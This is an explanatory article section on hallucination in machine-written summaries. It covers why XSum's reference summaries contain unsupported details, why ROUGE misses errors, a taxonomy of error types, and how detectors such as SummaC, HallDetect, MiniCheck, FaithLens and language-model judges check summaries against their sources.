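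The ranking of models can also depend on whether hallucination is measured in summaries or in words. PtGen and BertS2S had nearly the same share of summaries with extrinsic hallucinations, but PtGen's hallucinations were longer. The annotators marked 12,075 words as extrinsic in PtGen's summaries and 9,302 in BertS2S's.

### Why the journalists' summaries failed too

Surprisingly, the last row of the table shows that professional journalists, writing about their own stories, produced unsupported material about as often as the models did. The explanation is in how Narayan, Cohen and Lapata built XSum (*Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, 2018).

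"Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!" (2018) introduced a summarisation task designed so that a system couldn't solve it by copying. The dataset contains 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017. BBC articles often open with a sentence that says what the story is about, so the paper removes the first sentence of each article and uses it as the summary of the rest. The articles average 431 words and the summaries 23. About 36 percent of the words in the summaries do not occur in the article, compared with 17 percent in a similar collection from CNN. For pairs of adjacent words, the figures are 83 and 54 percent.

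Some of these opening sentences work well as summaries. In one article, a small recreational plane lands on a beach south-west of Lisbon and kills a middle-aged man and a young girl. The opening sentence mentions a light aircraft, a beach in Portugal, a man and a child, all of which a reader could infer from the rest of the article.

But a journalist writes the opening sentence for someone who hasn't read anything yet, and has no reason to repeat its details further down. In the article about Zac Goldsmith and the London mayoral election, the remaining text begins with "The Richmond Park and North Kingston MP" because the removed opening sentence had named him. That sentence also gave the year of the election, 2016, which appears nowhere else in the article.

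Training on thousands of such pairs from XSum rewarded systems for adding details that the article lacked, and they learned to add them. The journalists knew those details, but the systems often lacked the information and generated something of the right kind, such as the first name "Nigel".

The 73 to 79 percent therefore includes both misreading and successful imitation of the training examples, and the study can't separate the two. The intrinsic column is better evidence of misreading, because the systems' rates there are more than twice the journalists' 7.4 percent, a statistically significant difference.

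Maynez and colleagues argued that if hallucination is a problem for one-sentence summaries, it must also be a problem for longer ones, which are harder to write. That may be so, but the error rate for one-sentence summaries does not apply to longer ones. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) had annotators judge 1,000 system summaries from XSum and 1,250 from a collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles, whose summaries average three sentences. The annotators found errors in 92 percent of the XSum summaries and 43 percent of the others. The PtGen design produced summaries with errors for more than 96 percent of XSum articles and 26 percent of the CNN and Daily Mail ones, where it could copy whole sentences. The gap fits the idea that rewording creates errors, but XSum also has the worse problem with its reference summaries,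 so rewording may not account for all of the gap.

FRANK took its XSum summaries from the study by Maynez and colleagues, which allows a rough comparison of their counting methods. Maynez and colleagues counted an error only when all annotators agreed, and found errors in 73.1 percent of BertS2S summaries. FRANK required only a majority and found errors in 83 percent. FRANK also used fewer articles and counted garbled grammar as an error, so the voting rule may not explain the whole difference.

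Human reference summaries can still contain information that isn't in the source text. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five leading models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. One of its five data sets, SciNews, pairs research papers with summaries for the general public. When automatic checkers could use only the research paper as evidence, the human summaries averaged 0.689 on a scale from 0 to 1, and every model scored higher, from 0.724 to 0.752. The human writers had explained the science with background knowledge that wasn't in the paper. When the checkers could also search the web, the human scores rose to about the level of the other four data sets, where the human summaries scored higher even without the web.

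### Why counting shared words does not work

For years, researchers scored summaries mainly with ROUGE, which Lin, in *ROUGE*, introduced in 2004. ROUGE compares a system's summary with one or more summaries written by people. Its basic version counts n-grams, which are sequences of n words:

ROUGE-N = n-grams in the human summary that also occur in the system's summary ÷ all n-grams in the human summary

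ROUGE-1 counts single words shared with the human summary, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. Suppose the human summary is "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one of its three word pairs, "the gunman", so both score 1/3 on ROUGE-2, although the second says the gunman did the killing. ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest series of words that occur in the same order in both texts, scores the first candidate 0.75 and the second 0.5, so a sentence that reverses killer and victim still gets half the maximum score.

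Lin tested ROUGE against human judgements of how much of the important content a summary covered. ROUGE was not designed to detect unsupported claims, and it compares a system's summary with a human-written one, not with the article. If the human summary contains unsupported details, as in XSum, reproducing them raises the system's ROUGE score.

One of PtGen's summaries begins "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London". The article was about a Conservative winning his party's nomination. The summary's ROUGE-1 score was 45.7 out of 100, well above PtGen's average of 30.0, because it shares words such as "Goldsmith", "London" and "Conservative" with the journalist's sentence. (This score also takes into account how many of the system's own words match.)

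Maynez and colleagues measured how closely several automatic scores followed the annotators' judgements of faithfulness. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the summaries in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.197. BERTScore, which compares words by meaning instead of spelling, did no better, at 0.190. The highest correlation, 0.431, came from an entailment classifier, a program that estimates whether the article implies the summary. All the scores correlated less with truth than with faithfulness, at 0.264 for the entailment classifier and 0.125 for ROUGE-1.

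A correlation of 0.431 is only moderate, but the classifier was still useful. When the researchers used it to pick the best of the four systems' summaries for each article, 31.5 percent of the selected summaries were faithful, compared with 26.9 percent for BertS2S, while ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9. Entailment is a limited test of a summary, however, because one that simply repeats the article's first sentence would always pass.

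Although ROUGE is generally poor at detecting errors, Pagnoni and colleagues found that ROUGE-L picks up invented material better than other errors, presumably because invented words rarely appear in the human summary. It did not help detect errors about who did what, which can occur even when a summary uses all the right words.

### The forms that errors take

FRANK sorts errors by which part of the statement is wrong. The examples below adapt those of Pagnoni and colleagues. The source is again the text about the FDA's 2019 approval of the first Ebola vaccine. It also says that scientists sequenced the virus's DNA before running clinical trials, and that they think a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready this year.

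| Category | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The action or relation | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine in 2019. |
| Entity | Who or what is involved | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019. |
| Circumstance | Time, place, manner or certainty | The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2014. |
| Coreference | What a pronoun refers to | The FDA approved the Ebola vaccine. They say a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely this year. |
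| Discourse link | The order or cause that joins statements | Scientists ran successful trials and then sequenced the virus's DNA. |
| Out of article | The source lacks the information | China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. |
| Grammar | The sentence is too garbled to check | The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started. |

The out-of-article category contains unsupported additions, and the categories above it contain mostly contradictions. The most common errors were out-of-article and entity errors in XSum, and entity and coreference errors in the CNN and Daily Mail summaries. XSum summaries are one sentence long, so they can't have coreference or linking errors between sentences.

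Annotators agreed more on whether a sentence contained an error (kappa 0.58) than on the error's category (kappa 0.39, where all three had found an error). This is understandable, because the categories overlap in practice. For example, *InFi-Check* (2026), which uses much the same scheme, includes a case where a prediction that cinema takings "should still reach the $9 billion" becomes a statement that they "reached" it. *InFi-Check* classes this as a predicate error, but it could also be a circumstance error, because FRANK's definition of circumstance includes certainty. For someone checking a summary, knowing the common forms of error is more useful than settling which category each belongs to.

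Swapped names and numbers are the simplest input-conflicting errors. In another *InFi-Check* example, a shooting that killed ten students and two teachers becomes one that killed two students and ten teachers. Every number and noun in the false version is in the source, so a checker who looks only for new words will miss the error.

Merged events are harder to notice. Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-SUMMER*, give the example of an assistant that suggests the series *Young Sheldon* on Netflix, learns that the user has only the streaming service Peacock, and then suggests *Brooklyn 99* or *The Office*. The summary has the assistant recommending *Young Sheldon* on Peacock, which combines the first suggestion with the second service. (It also renames the other series "Brooklyn 90".)

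Invented details are often explanations. In another of their examples, a user asks for a steak recipe and the summary adds that this was "probably because they were hungry". That's a reasonable guess, but the conversation does not support it.

A summary can also drop qualifiers, including the attribution of a claim to its speaker. If an assistant says it is looking up a recipe, the summary should report only that it said so, because the transcript can't show that it looked. Ramnath and colleagues found that 20.8 percent of the summaries they studied presented at least one such statement as fact. They don't count these as hallucinations because the error is harmless in casual conversation, though it could matter in a summary of a customer's call to a bank.

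### Lost qualifiers in science summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined qualifiers on a larger scale. They collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models, the newest of which they tested in March 2025. They looked for three ways in which a summary can make a conclusion broader than the original:

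- It drops the quantity, so that a finding about some of the participants becomes a claim about a whole group, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- It changes the past tense to the present, so that what happened in one sample becomes what happens in general.
- It turns a finding into advice. "OCD patients benefit from CBT" (cognitive behavioural therapy) becomes a recommendation to use CBT.

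Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. Asking it to avoid inaccuracies raised the number to 80. The rate in summaries by Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet did not differ significantly from the rate in the original abstracts, so the fault isn't inevitable. For full clinical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those experts wrote for a medical journal's digest.

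Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether a summary's conclusions went beyond the original, not whether the broader conclusions were justified. They also counted changes of tense, although many readers would see "the drug reduces pain" as ordinary summary style. The most frequent change, however, was the loss of a quantity, which is harder to excuse. A summary can make any of these changes without getting a name, date or number wrong, so a checker who verifies only those details would pass it.

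### Which errors persist in current models

The garbled grammar of the early systems has largely gone, but most of the other forms remain. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues asked each of their five models to write an abstract of their own paper, which was unpublished and so could not have been in the training data. The prompt told the models to preserve quantities and not to go beyond the text. All five abstracts contained at least one error, and the researchers list eight in total. Among them:

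- Claude's abstract mentions eight linguistic measures, but the paper has seven.
- Gemini's abstract calls a fact-checking method "FactCheck". Its name is FaStFact.
- GPT's abstract puts Claude closest to the human writers in the human evaluation. The paper puts GPT closest.
- Qwen's abstract gives a range of 0.08 to 0.13 for one method. The paper gives only a range of 0.04 to 0.13 for four methods together.
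- Kimi's abstract says that GPT and Claude are the most alike in style, but the paper doesn't single out any pair.

One of the other three errors is doubtful. When the models acted as judges, letting them score their own summaries reduced the human lead. According to Gemini's abstract, this mainly affected informativeness and faithfulness. The researchers mark that as an error because in their text they link the effect to coherence and conciseness. But their own table partly supports the claim, since the lead shrinks most on faithfulness, by an average of 0.14 points, against 0.08 for coherence and 0.07 for conciseness. When a source contradicts itself, the label depends on which part the checker reads.

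This is only one document, so it can't show how often these errors occur. In the broader comparison, human raters scored the human summaries higher for faithfulness than the five models' average on all five data sets, by 0.29 to 0.38 points on a five-point scale. When Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues commissioned new human summaries that no model could have seen, the gap grew to between 0.32 and 0.45 points. These gaps are modest, and stronger models have come out since.

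Ramnath and colleagues had an older model, Llama 3.3 70B, summarise 192 conversations between people and an AI assistant. Annotators found at least one hallucination in 70.3 percent of the summaries, under a definition broad enough to include putting two turns of the conversation in the wrong order. Most kinds of error appeared in roughly 15 to 30 percent of summaries, typically in a single sentence. Invented material tended to come at the end of a summary, while swapped speakers, wrong links and changed meanings were mostly in the middle.

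Human checkers miss many of these errors. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), a reviewer rechecked summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which five language models had all flagged at least one sentence. The reviewer confirmed that 50 to 89 percent of the flagged sentences were unfaithful, depending on the data set. The missed errors included substituted names, distorted events, overstatements and claims attributed to the wrong source.

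### Longer sources

Longer papers are harder to summarise faithfully. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues divided the SciNews papers into three groups by length. This time the scores came from the models acting as judges, and the human lead in faithfulness was 0.26 points for the shortest papers and 0.57 for the longest.

The mix of errors may also change. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) classifies errors in summaries of whole books and finds that 95 percent are extrinsic. Nearly all the rest are wrong relations or wrong entities. By contrast, most of the eight errors in the abstracts contradict the paper. Models may invent more when they summarise a book, but the relevant passage is also much harder to find in a book than in a paper. A checker who misses it will label a claim unsupported when the book actually contradicts or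 supports it.

Summaries of long stories can also contain mistakes that are hardly possible in summaries of short news items. *LongNovel* (2026), a test built from novels and chapters of roughly 16,000 to 100,000 tokens, has separate categories for events in the wrong order and for wrong causes. To check a claim about order or cause, a reader may have to compare distant chapters, and much of the evidence is implied by dialogue. The test can't be used to estimate how common these errors are, because many of them were inserted deliberately to balance the set.

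## Checking a text against its source

Checking every claim in a summary by hand is slow, so researchers have built *detectors*, programs that label a claim or a whole text as supported or hallucinated. Most detectors follow some version of a procedure that also works by hand: split the output into claims, find the source passages relevant to each claim, test the claim against them, and combine the results.

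A small example comes from Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*. An eight-sentence news article reports that a city council has approved a transit plan, which allocates $4.2 million to extending a light-rail line by three stations. Mayor Lena Ortiz expects shorter commutes, and council member David Hsu voted against the plan. A summary makes three claims:

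1. The council approved spending $4.2 million on a longer light-rail line.
2. Mayor Ortiz opposed the expansion.
3. The new stations will have underground parking.

The article supports the first claim and doesn't mention parking. Oukelmoun and colleagues treat the second claim as a contradiction, because the mayor speaks well of the expansion and the opposition came from Hsu. (Strictly, a mayor could expect shorter commutes and still oppose the cost.)

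### Splitting the output into claims

A sentence is the easiest unit to check, but it can contain several claims. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of an interview about airlines that blame their problems on the weather and on labour disputes. An expert accepts the excuse about the weather but not the one about labour. A summary reports that airlines call both factors beyond their control, "but experts disagree". Of the four claims in that sentence, only the claim that experts disagree about the weather is wrong. Labelling the whole sentence "unsupported" would be correct but wouldn't show which claim to fix.

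Many detectors use a language model to split the summary into claims. The model may correct a mistake while rewriting a sentence, and the detector then checks a claim that the summary never made. Oukelmoun and colleagues' detector, HallDetect, guards against this by instructing the model to copy each claim exactly as written, however implausible.

Copying leaves pronouns unresolved. "She opposed it" can't be checked without knowing who "she" is, and Oukelmoun and colleagues call this their detector's main weakness because it leads to false contradictions. A model can first rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, but if it picks the wrong person, it introduces a new error. HallDetect also extracts at most ten claims, so it can leave part of a long summary unchecked.

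Splitting a text into very small claims can hide an error. Suppose a summary says that scientists ran vaccine trials and then sequenced the virus's DNA, but in the source the sequencing came first. If the checker splits this into one claim about the trials and another about the sequencing, the source supports both. The checker also has to treat the order of events as a claim, along with any cause or comparison.

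Splitting sentences further makes little difference to the scores of detectors that can handle several facts at once. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 to split the claims in 12 data sets, then ran ten detectors on the results. The detectors' average scores changed by between −0.2 and +0.5 points out of 100. Resolving pronouns improved none of the scores and lowered one by 0.3 points. Most of the texts in these data sets were already single sentences, so the result doesn't show that a detector can check a whole summary at once. Splitting is still useful for showing a reader where an error is.

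### Finding the passages

A person checking the claim about the mayor would search the source for her name. A detector can search in a similar way, or it can test the claim against each part of the source in turn. The second method is slower but avoids missing a passage that uses different words.

It is hard to choose how large the parts should be. A contradiction in one sentence is easy to overlook in a long passage, but very short passages separate facts that belong together. Even the first transit claim needs two sentences to support it fully, one reporting that the council approved the plan and the other giving the $4.2 million figure.

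HallDetect tests each claim against the document at five scales, from the whole text down to sixteenths of it, using up to 31 overlapping pieces. It keeps the piece that most strongly supports the claim and, separately, the piece that most strongly contradicts it. Using several scales makes it more likely that one piece will contain all the evidence. But each extra piece also adds another chance of a false contradiction, for example from a sentence about a different vote.

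### Combining the verdicts

The simplest score for a whole summary is the share of its claims that the source supports. *HalluScan* (2026) subtracts this share from 1 to get a hallucination score, so a summary with one unsupported claim out of ten scores 0.1. A stricter rule fails the whole summary if any claim fails, which suits a reader who needs a summary with no errors.

The strict rule also multiplies the detector's mistakes. In *Averaging Bias*, a person and several language models labelled the same 492 sentences from 100 summaries. The labels from the best model, Qwen3-32B, differed from the person's on 10 to 14 percent of sentences, depending on the data set, and those from Llama 3.1 8B differed on up to 29 percent. If a detector wrongly flags one faithful sentence in ten and its mistakes are independent, it will fail 41 percent of five-sentence summaries that contain no errors.

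### Entailment models

The oldest detectors still in wide use rely on entailment. An entailment model takes two texts and returns the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). If the first text is the source and the second is a claim, these outputs correspond to a supported claim, a contradiction and an unsupported addition. In *NLI to the Rescue*, Badathala, Saxena and Bhattacharyya use this correspondence directly to classify summaries.

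Early attempts to check summaries this way did little better than guessing. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, attributed this to a mismatch in length, since the models had learned from pairs of single sentences but researchers were giving them whole articles. Their example, which is in the code repository (tingofurro, *SummaC*), is a short article about Arcadia Planitia, a possible landing site on Mars. The last sentence of the summary calls the site ideal for future missions, which the article doesn't support. When the model compared the whole article with the whole summary, it still gave a probability of 0.91 that the article entailed the summary.

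SummaC instead compares every sentence of the article with every sentence of the summary. The table below paraphrases the sentences and gives the probability of entailment for each pair.

| Article | The site has strange shapes | The area might be made of glaciers | This makes the site ideal for missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists are studying Mars, partly to find landing sites | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
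| One possible site has strange, winding features | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The shapes could be signs of glaciers | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| The site is in the northern lowlands | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest in column** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

The highest number in each column shows how well the best article sentence supports that part of the summary. The simple version of SummaC averages the three:

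(0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) ÷ 3 = 0.67

Without its last sentence, the summary would score 0.985. The column maximum of 0.04 makes the problem clear, but the average partly hides it. With nine sentences at 0.98 and one at 0.04, the average would be 0.89.

The published code gives different scores for the same example: 0.582 for the full summary and 0.877 without its last sentence. These figures imply that the last sentence scored slightly below zero, which is impossible for a probability. This is probably because the code subtracts the probability of contradiction. Anyone comparing SummaC scores therefore needs to know which version produced them.

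A second version of SummaC uses every value in the column instead of only the highest, so a single outlier affects the score less. It counts how many article sentences fall into each range of probability, and a small trained layer turns those counts into a score.

Laban and colleagues tested both versions on six data sets of human-labeled summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faithful summaries a detector passes and the share of unfaithful ones it catches, so guessing scores 50 percent. The simple version scored 72.1 percent and the trained version 74.4 percent. An entailment model given the whole article at once scored 61.3 percent.

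The benefit of comparing sentence pairs instead of whole texts depends on the entailment model. With a model trained on one standard entailment dataset, the simple method scored 56.4 percent on whole texts and 70.3 percent on sentence pairs. With a model also trained on a second dataset, it scored 72.1 percent either way. The trained version of the method did slightly better when it paired each summary sentence with two article sentences at a time instead of one (74.7 against 74.4 percent), possibly because some evidence spans two sentences.

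### Using the contradiction output

SummaC's table contains only support, so a low column could mean a contradiction or an addition. HallDetect uses both outputs:

claim score = highest probability of entailment − highest probability of contradiction

Oukelmoun and colleagues give these values for the transit summary. They are illustrative, not measured.

| Claim | Best support | Best contradiction | Score |
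|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved the spending | 0.93 | 0.04 | +0.89 |
| The mayor opposed the expansion | 0.18 | 0.86 | −0.68 |
| The stations will have underground parking | 0.06 | 0.21 | −0.15 |

The claim about the mayor has a high contradiction value, while the claim about parking has low values in both columns. A reader can therefore tell the two kinds of error apart and look up the article sentence each number is based on.

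HallDetect's pass-or-fail result for a whole summary does not distinguish between these kinds of error. A summary fails if any claim scores zero or less. If all the scores are positive, HallDetect takes their geometric mean and fails the summary if the mean is 0.5 or lower. A summary can therefore pass even if it adds a claim that the source doesn't support. For example, nine claims at 0.9 and one unsupported claim at 0.02 have a geometric mean of about 0.62, so the summary would pass. With only two claims at 0.9 instead of nine, the mean would be about 0.25 and the summary would fail.

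In tests on news summaries, HallDetect caught 96 to 100 percent of the hallucinated ones, but only 58 to 64 percent of the summaries it flagged were hallucinated. Researchers call the first figure recall and the second precision, and often combine them into an F1 score, which is high only if both are. HallDetect's F1 was 0.73 to 0.77, depending on which language model split the claims. That is not far above the 0.68 a program would score by flagging every summary, if about 52 percent of them contain errors, as in another study's version of the same collection. On summaries of dialogue, HallDetect's precision was at best 0.22, so at least 78 percent of its flags were false alarms.

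Badathala and colleagues tested the three-way classification. Their best entailment model reached an F1 of 0.75 without special training and 0.81 after training on similar summaries. But two-thirds of the "intrinsic" examples in their data set were made by a program that swapped a name in a summary for another from the article. Many of the rest carried labels from Maynez and colleagues, whose "intrinsic" errors don't always contradict the article. The 0.81 may therefore overstate how well the model separates contradictions from additions. The model also confused the two when a summary contained both, which is less of a problem if the detector labels each claim separately.

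*Faithful by Design* (2026) reports both outputs, the probability of entailment and the probability of contradiction, as averages across the sentences of each summary. It covers 1,800 clinical trial summaries written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These averages can show which kind of error is more common in a large batch, but one dose that contradicts the trial record would hardly change the average for a long summary. The method also compares each sentence with the entire trial record, so it has the mismatch in length that SummaC was designed to avoid.

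### Asking the same question of both texts

Other detectors use questions instead of an entailment test. A program generates questions from the summary, answers them from the source, and compares the answers with those in the summary. It might generate "Who opposed the expansion?" from the claim about the mayor. The answer from the summary is "Mayor Ortiz" and the answer from the article is "David Hsu", so the claim fails. A question about the new stations' parking has no answer in the article.

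FEQA and QAGS, two detectors from 2020, generate their questions from the summary. QuestEval (2021) also generates questions from the source, which can reveal what the summary leaves out. A detector can fail at each stage by generating a poor question, answering it wrongly, or treating two equivalent answers as different. FEQA compares answers by the words they share, so it would not match "light aircraft" with "small recreational plane".

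These methods are also slow. On the SummaC benchmark, FEQA processed 34 documents a minute and QuestEval 23, while both versions of SummaC processed more than 430. FEQA scored 58.7 percent and QuestEval 69.4 percent. QAFactEval (2022) improved every stage. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that it gained 14 percent on the SummaC benchmark, and they consider question answering the most effective approach to factual consistency. But on the XSum summaries labelled by Maynez and colleagues, Badathala and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 65.0 percent for QAFactEval and 77.0 percent for an entailment model.

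### Small trained checkers

General entailment data contains few examples like the interview about airlines, where a sentence makes several claims and the evidence is in different places. Collecting real errors with human labels is expensive, so Tang and colleagues had language models write training examples for MiniCheck. One of their methods works as follows:

1. Take a sentence written by a person and split it into separate facts.
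2. For each fact, have GPT-4 write two sentences that support it only in combination. For "Ana is older than Ben", these could be "Ana was born in 1980" and "Ben was born in 1985".
3. Have GPT-4 write a passage that includes all these sentences. The passage supports the original claim.
4. Leave out one of the sentences and generate the passage again. The claim should now lack support, and GPT-4 checks that it does.

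Passages generated this way can be artificial, so a second method starts with real documents. GPT-4 summarises part of a document in one sentence. The researchers then delete sentences from that part one at a time and test which claims the remaining text no longer supports.

The two methods produced about 14,000 examples, and Tang and colleagues added 21,000 from an existing entailment collection. The invented failures mostly come from removing evidence, so the model learns much more from them about unsupported additions than about contradictions. The entailment collection does contain contradictions, but the researchers labeled both these and neutral examples "unsupported". Their best model has 770 million parameters, and they report that it matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost.

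FaithLens, from December 2025, is an 8-billion-parameter model that explains its verdicts. To create its training data, Si and colleagues gave existing examples to DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, which wrote a chain of reasoning, an explanation and a label for each. They kept an example only if the label was correct, the explanation made the model they were training more confident of the right answer, and the example helped with a varied set of other cases. This reduced about 52,000 examples to 28,000. They then trained the model further, rewarding it for a correct label, the right format, and an explanation that led an untrained model to the correct answer.

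Si and colleagues compared FaithLens with other detectors on 12 data sets that included summaries, dialogue and answers based on retrieved documents. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and hallucinated claims, on a scale of 0 to 100. The costs are for 1,200 checks.

| Detector | All 12 data sets | CNN and Daily Mail summaries | XSum summaries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
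| FaithLens | 86.4 | 84.9 | 79.0 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | 87.9 | 72.7 | $15.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 84.4 | 86.8 | 76.8 | $1.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0 | 74.1 | 73.6 | $11.40 |
| o3 | 82.1 | 67.8 | 77.2 | $8.80 |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 80.7 | 70.0 | 72.7 | not given |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 62.3 | 74.9 | $7.30 |

FaithLens is very cheap for its accuracy, but its 0.3-point lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to show which is better. Stronger general models have also come out since, and the ranking changes between the two collections of news summaries. The researchers used a cleaned version of the data because about 9 percent of the original examples were ambiguous and nearly 7 percent had the wrong label. Real summaries also contain ambiguous claims, so accuracy in everyday use may be lower.

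HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, dates from late 2023 and is smaller still. It gives a text a consistency score from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 usually counts as a hallucination. Checking 2,000 tokens takes about 1.5 seconds on an ordinary processor. Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025), in *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, tested it on HaluEval, a collection in which ChatGPT wrote plausible but wrong answers and summaries. HHEM was 76.9 percent accurate on short answers but only 55.8 percent accurate on summaries, where it caught 32 percent of the hallucinated ones. It gives a single score for the whole summary, and one wrong detail among many correct sentences barely lowers that score. When they checked the summaries in segments and retrieved passages for each, the share caught rose to 54 percent, but the retrieval took about eight hours, compared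 with ten minutes for HHEM alone.

### Language models as judges

A general language model can detect hallucinations without special training. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash an article and a summary. The prompt defined hallucination as information that the article doesn't support. The models had to give a reason, followed by the shortest stretch of the summary that contained a hallucination, or "none". A program then converted each reply into a label.

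The two models were tested on news summaries from two collections with human labels. On QAGS-C, where 51.9 percent of the summaries were hallucinated, GPT-5 Mini agreed with the labels 86.0 percent of the time and Gemini 87.7 percent. On SummEval the figures were 88.7 and 86.9 percent, but only 18.4 percent of those summaries were hallucinated, so a program that marked every summary as free of hallucination would have agreed with the labels 81.6 percent of the time. Two people who reviewed disputed cases, and could see the models' reasons, often sided with the models, so some of the models' apparent mistakes were probably faulty human labels.

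The models also differed in what they classified as a hallucination. GPT-5 Mini was the only model that found no hallucination in 11 of the 41 disputed QAGS-C summaries, and the reviewers disagreed with it on all 11. With this prompt, a model reports only the first error, so the prompt can't be used to count the errors in a summary.

Small models can be poor judges. Oukelmoun and colleagues compressed three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to run on a home computer and asked them to reason before giving a verdict. The F1 on news summaries was as low as 0.32, for Llama 3.1 8B. Larger models are better but cost more. At the price in the FaithLens comparison, one check by GPT-5.2 costs about 1.3 cents, but even a short text can need many checks. Tang and colleagues cite machine-written biographies of 110 to 150 words that contain 26 to 41 claims. Checking each claim against five documents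 would take 130 to 205 checks and cost roughly $1.70 to $2.60 per biography. Judging a whole text in one prompt is cheaper, but the model may then overlook individual claims.

Judges may also favour longer texts, items in a particular position, or text that resembles their own, regardless of the source. *HalluScan* tries to reduce the length and position biases by giving the judge explicit criteria and shuffling the claims. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that verdicts can change from one prompt or run to the next, and point to FaithBench, a collection of difficult cases on which detectors disagree.

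*HalluScan* also tells its judge to use the supplied context "and general knowledge", although its formula counts only claims that the context supports. A judge that follows this instruction may use general knowledge to pass a true claim that the context doesn't support.

### Marking words instead of claims

Span-level taggers check a text without splitting it into claims. LettuceDetect, for example, labels each token of an output as supported or hallucinated. It builds on data sets such as RAGTruth, in which people marked the unsupported words in models' answers and summaries. In the transit summary, a tagger could mark only the word "opposed", which shows the reader where to look. Atasoy and colleagues describe RAG-HAT, which passes the marked words to a stronger language model for correction.

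Deciding what to mark is harder when the error lies in a combination of details. In the summary that said the assistant recommended *Young Sheldon* on Peacock, either the series or the service could be the wrong word, so two people who agree about the error might mark different words.

### What runs on a laptop

In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (June 2026), Faujdar and Kadvani compared detectors that need no specialised hardware. They used 3,000 examples from each of HaluEval's three tasks (question answering, dialogue and summarisation). They set each detector's threshold on 1,000 of each task's examples and tested the detector on the other 2,000.

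Three of the detectors, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and semantic similarity, measure how similar a text is to its source. Semantic similarity compares the meaning of whole texts. The fourth detector is an entailment model, and a combined detector adds the entailment model's score to the semantic similarity score. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC) for each detector, which is the chance that it gives a random hallucinated text a higher hallucination score than a random faithful one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

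| Detector | Question answering | Dialogue | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.817 | 0.612 | 0.563 |
| Semantic similarity | 0.736 | 0.656 | 0.528 |
| BERTScore | 0.821 | 0.637 | 0.469 |
| Entailment model | 0.795 | 0.713 | 0.567 |
| Similarity and entailment combined | 0.873 | 0.749 | 0.574 |

The combined detector did best in all three tasks, though its lead in summarisation was too small to be statistically reliable. The similarity detector's good scores in question answering are misleading. Faujdar and Kadvani treated *greater* similarity to the source as a sign of hallucination, because ChatGPT's invented answers tend to share more words with the source than the correct ones, some of which are only a name or number. A real system's hallucinations may not follow that pattern. The entailment scores are more likely to carry over to other texts because they depend on whether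 the source supports the answer, although the entailment model also wrongly flagged some very short correct answers.

Much of the entailment model's poor performance on summarisation in the table comes from truncated sources. The model received only the first 800 characters of each document, and the median document had 3,458. Raising the limit to 1,600 characters increased the AUC from 0.567 to 0.629. At 3,200 characters, the AUC fell to 0.577 because most inputs were then longer than the 512 tokens the model was designed for.

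Faujdar and Kadvani then divided each document into blocks of 800 characters and compared every summary sentence with every block, much as SummaC does. Averaging each sentence's best score gave an AUC of 0.683. The stricter rule of using only the lowest of these scores reduced the AUC to 0.633, even though HaluEval's errors are often a single altered fact. It did raise F1 slightly, from 0.623 to 0.648. The method needs about 20 times as many comparisons and takes roughly five seconds per summary on the laptop. The detector would still rank a faithful summary as more suspicious than a hallucinated one about a third of the time.

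### Contradiction or unsupported addition

Few of these detectors say which kind of error they have found.

| Detector | Result | Separates contradictions from additions? |
|---|---|---|
| Three-way entailment model | One of three labels | Yes |
| HallDetect | Two probabilities per claim and one overall score | For each claim, but not in the overall score |
| SummaC | One score per summary | No |
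| Question answering | Agreement between answers | Not in the usual score, though a missing answer suggests an addition |
| MiniCheck and HHEM | A score for support | No |
| FaithLens | Supported or hallucinated, with an explanation | Only if the explanation does |
| Language model as judge | Whatever the prompt requests | Only if the prompt asks |
| LettuceDetect | Unsupported words | No |

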